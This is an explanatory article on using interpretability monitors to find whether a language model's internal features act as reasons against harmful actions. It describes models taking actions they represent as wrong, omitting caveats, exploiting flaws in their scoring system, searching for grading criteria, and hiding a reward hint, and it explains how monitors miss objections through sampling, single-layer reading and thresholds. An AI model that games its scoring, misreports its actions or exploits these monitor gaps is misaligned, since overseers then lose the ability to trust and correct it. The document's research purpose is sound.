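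Several of the patterns the investigator found involve reasons against an action. In some transcripts, the model seemed to represent a caveat as important but left it out of its answer. In others, it seemed to represent an action as wrong or against the rules, yet took it and described it as routine. Anthropic doesn't consider any of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment. The transcripts came from a pool of concerning cases, so they don't show how common the patterns are.

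In another pattern, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the descriptions suggested that it had decided to act before it began reasoning. If so, the objections in its written reasoning did not affect the decision. Finding an objection in the activations or the text doesn't prove that it had any influence.

### When a monitor finds no objection

A monitor's failure to find a reason against an action also doesn't show that the model had none. Another active feature may, for example, have suppressed the objection, as the "known answer" features suppress "can't answer" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

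Suppose the user's demand in the invented example switches off the "harm recognised" feature. The log-odds are then 2, and a monitor finds no objection. If a researcher removes the demand but holds the harm feature at zero, the log-odds fall by 5, to −3. If the researcher also lets the harm feature respond, they fall by 7, to −5. The extra fall of 2 comes from the harm feature, which the demand had suppressed.

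A researcher can make this comparison without guessing which feature was silent by holding all other features fixed in one run and letting them respond in the other. A difference between the runs shows only that some features respond to the demand, so the researcher still has to check which ones became active and whether any of them is an objection. If several responses cancel out, the runs may not differ at all.

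A monitor can also miss an objection that is active. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was in a test by reading descriptions of its activations at 50 random tokens of each response. In a blackmail test, they detected this suspicion less often in the activations than in the model's written reasoning. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the suspicion appeared in a small part of them. Even the tokens next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. In a hypothetical example, if an objection is readable at 20 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 misses it 78 per cent of the time.

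A monitor could also miss a model's motive by reading only one layer. In another experiment, the researchers examined a model that others had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned these flaws, but those from two thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's specific habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, without the motive behind them.

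A monitor can also miss objections because of the concepts and thresholds chosen for it. A set of emotion vectors can't detect anything outside the directions they cover. When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview's training, it flagged a transcript only if one of the chosen features reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. That threshold makes sense for finding the worst cases among many, but an objection of ordinary strength won't reach it.

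Because of these limits, a result of "no objection found" applies only to the particular search that produced it. Researchers can make the result more informative by planting a known objection in similar prompts and measuring how often the monitor finds it. If the monitor finds 95 per cent of planted objections, finding none in a new case is some evidence that no similar objection was present, but it is little evidence if the monitor finds only 20 per cent.

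### Using a monitor to find what to test

Monitors can still be useful, because a finding can be worth investigating before anyone knows its sign. In one of the Opus 4.6 experiments, a user asked the model to work out a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its activations contained references to deception, which could suggest that it had planned to mislead the user.

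Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that these references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The descriptions also suggested that the model had already worked out 491 for itself. A test of this hypothesis with a different method, an attribution graph, supported it. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

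In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model switched to it, as though the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

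They also compared tools in an automated audit of the model with the hidden habit of exploiting scoring flaws. Agents that could read the descriptions identified the cause without access to the training data, while sparse-autoencoder features did not reliably help. However, the descriptions did not significantly increase the number of separate bad habits the agents found.

The most direct test is to change the content of a description and see how the model responds. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a hint in its instructions that even numbers earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. Odd answers became more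 common than they did after a random change of the same kind.

This result is better evidence of a reason than the effect of removing a feature. Removal shows that the output depended on something at that place in the network. If turning a reward into a penalty shifts the model's choice accordingly, that suggests the model used the content as a reason. But the same kind of edit worked only about half the time when it was used to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". A failed edit may mean that the hypothesis is wrong, or that the relevant information is in another layer or spread over several tokens.

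### What a defensible report would state

A report that calls a feature a reason against an action should let a reader work out which finding supports the claim and when it holds. For the harm feature in the invented example, such a report could look like this, with further invented figures for the tests across prompts:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Active on text about damage and injury |
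| Scale | Log-odds of deleting the database, with probabilities alongside |
| Baseline | Harm feature and demand both absent |
| Effect without the demand | −2 (from 4.7 to 0.7 per cent) |
| Effect with the demand | +1 (from 88.1 to 95.3 per cent) |
| Stability | Negative on 188 of 200 prompts without a demand, positive on 163 of 200 with one |
| Search for suppressed features | Removing the demand activated no further objections |
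| Verdict | Depends on context |

The two separate effects are the most useful entries, because no single attribution can replace them. An average of −0.5 doesn't show that the effect reverses. Gross parts of +0.5 and −1 show effects in both directions, but not that the direction depends on the user's demand. A better formula for a single score can't fix this in general, given the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues on complete methods.

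Testing every combination of features is impossible in a large model, so the researcher has to choose the main partners. Attributions can help with that choice, and so can checking which features change most when the researcher removes the one under study. Five on/off partners give 32 contexts, and comparing the output with and without the feature in each takes 64 runs per prompt, or 12,800 runs for 200 prompts. This is practical for investigating one incident, but not for checking every action of an agent with many users.

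A live monitor can do the simpler job of deciding whether a person should look at an action. For that, it only needs features that tend to be active when something is wrong, whether they promote the action or oppose it. For example, the "strategic manipulation" feature drew attention to a session in which Mythos Preview was searching for the criteria that would decide its grade, and no one needed to know the feature's sign to see that this was worth reviewing. The sign matters when someone wants to explain the action or to prevent it by changing the feature.

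The report should also state how strongly the researcher changed the feature. Increasing and decreasing the "unsafe and risky code" feature both reduce the credential search. A single test at one strength would have suggested that the feature opposes the search if the researcher had increased it, or supports the search if the researcher had decreased it. Seeing both effects requires testing several strengths, including ones the feature reaches on its own. It also helps to record what the model did instead, such as refusing or writing an ordinary solution.

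If removing the harm feature made the deletion more likely in all 32 contexts and on nearly all prompts, a researcher could call the feature a reason against the deletion in the situations tested. The researcher would need more evidence to claim that the model avoided the deletion because it recognised the harm. An edit to the content that changes the model's choice in the expected way would be one example of such evidence.

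Even then, the result applies to only one version of the model. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview at different stages of its later training and found that the causal effects of individual features often changed. A feature that made an action less likely in one version may make it more likely in the next, so the researcher has to repeat the tests after further training.
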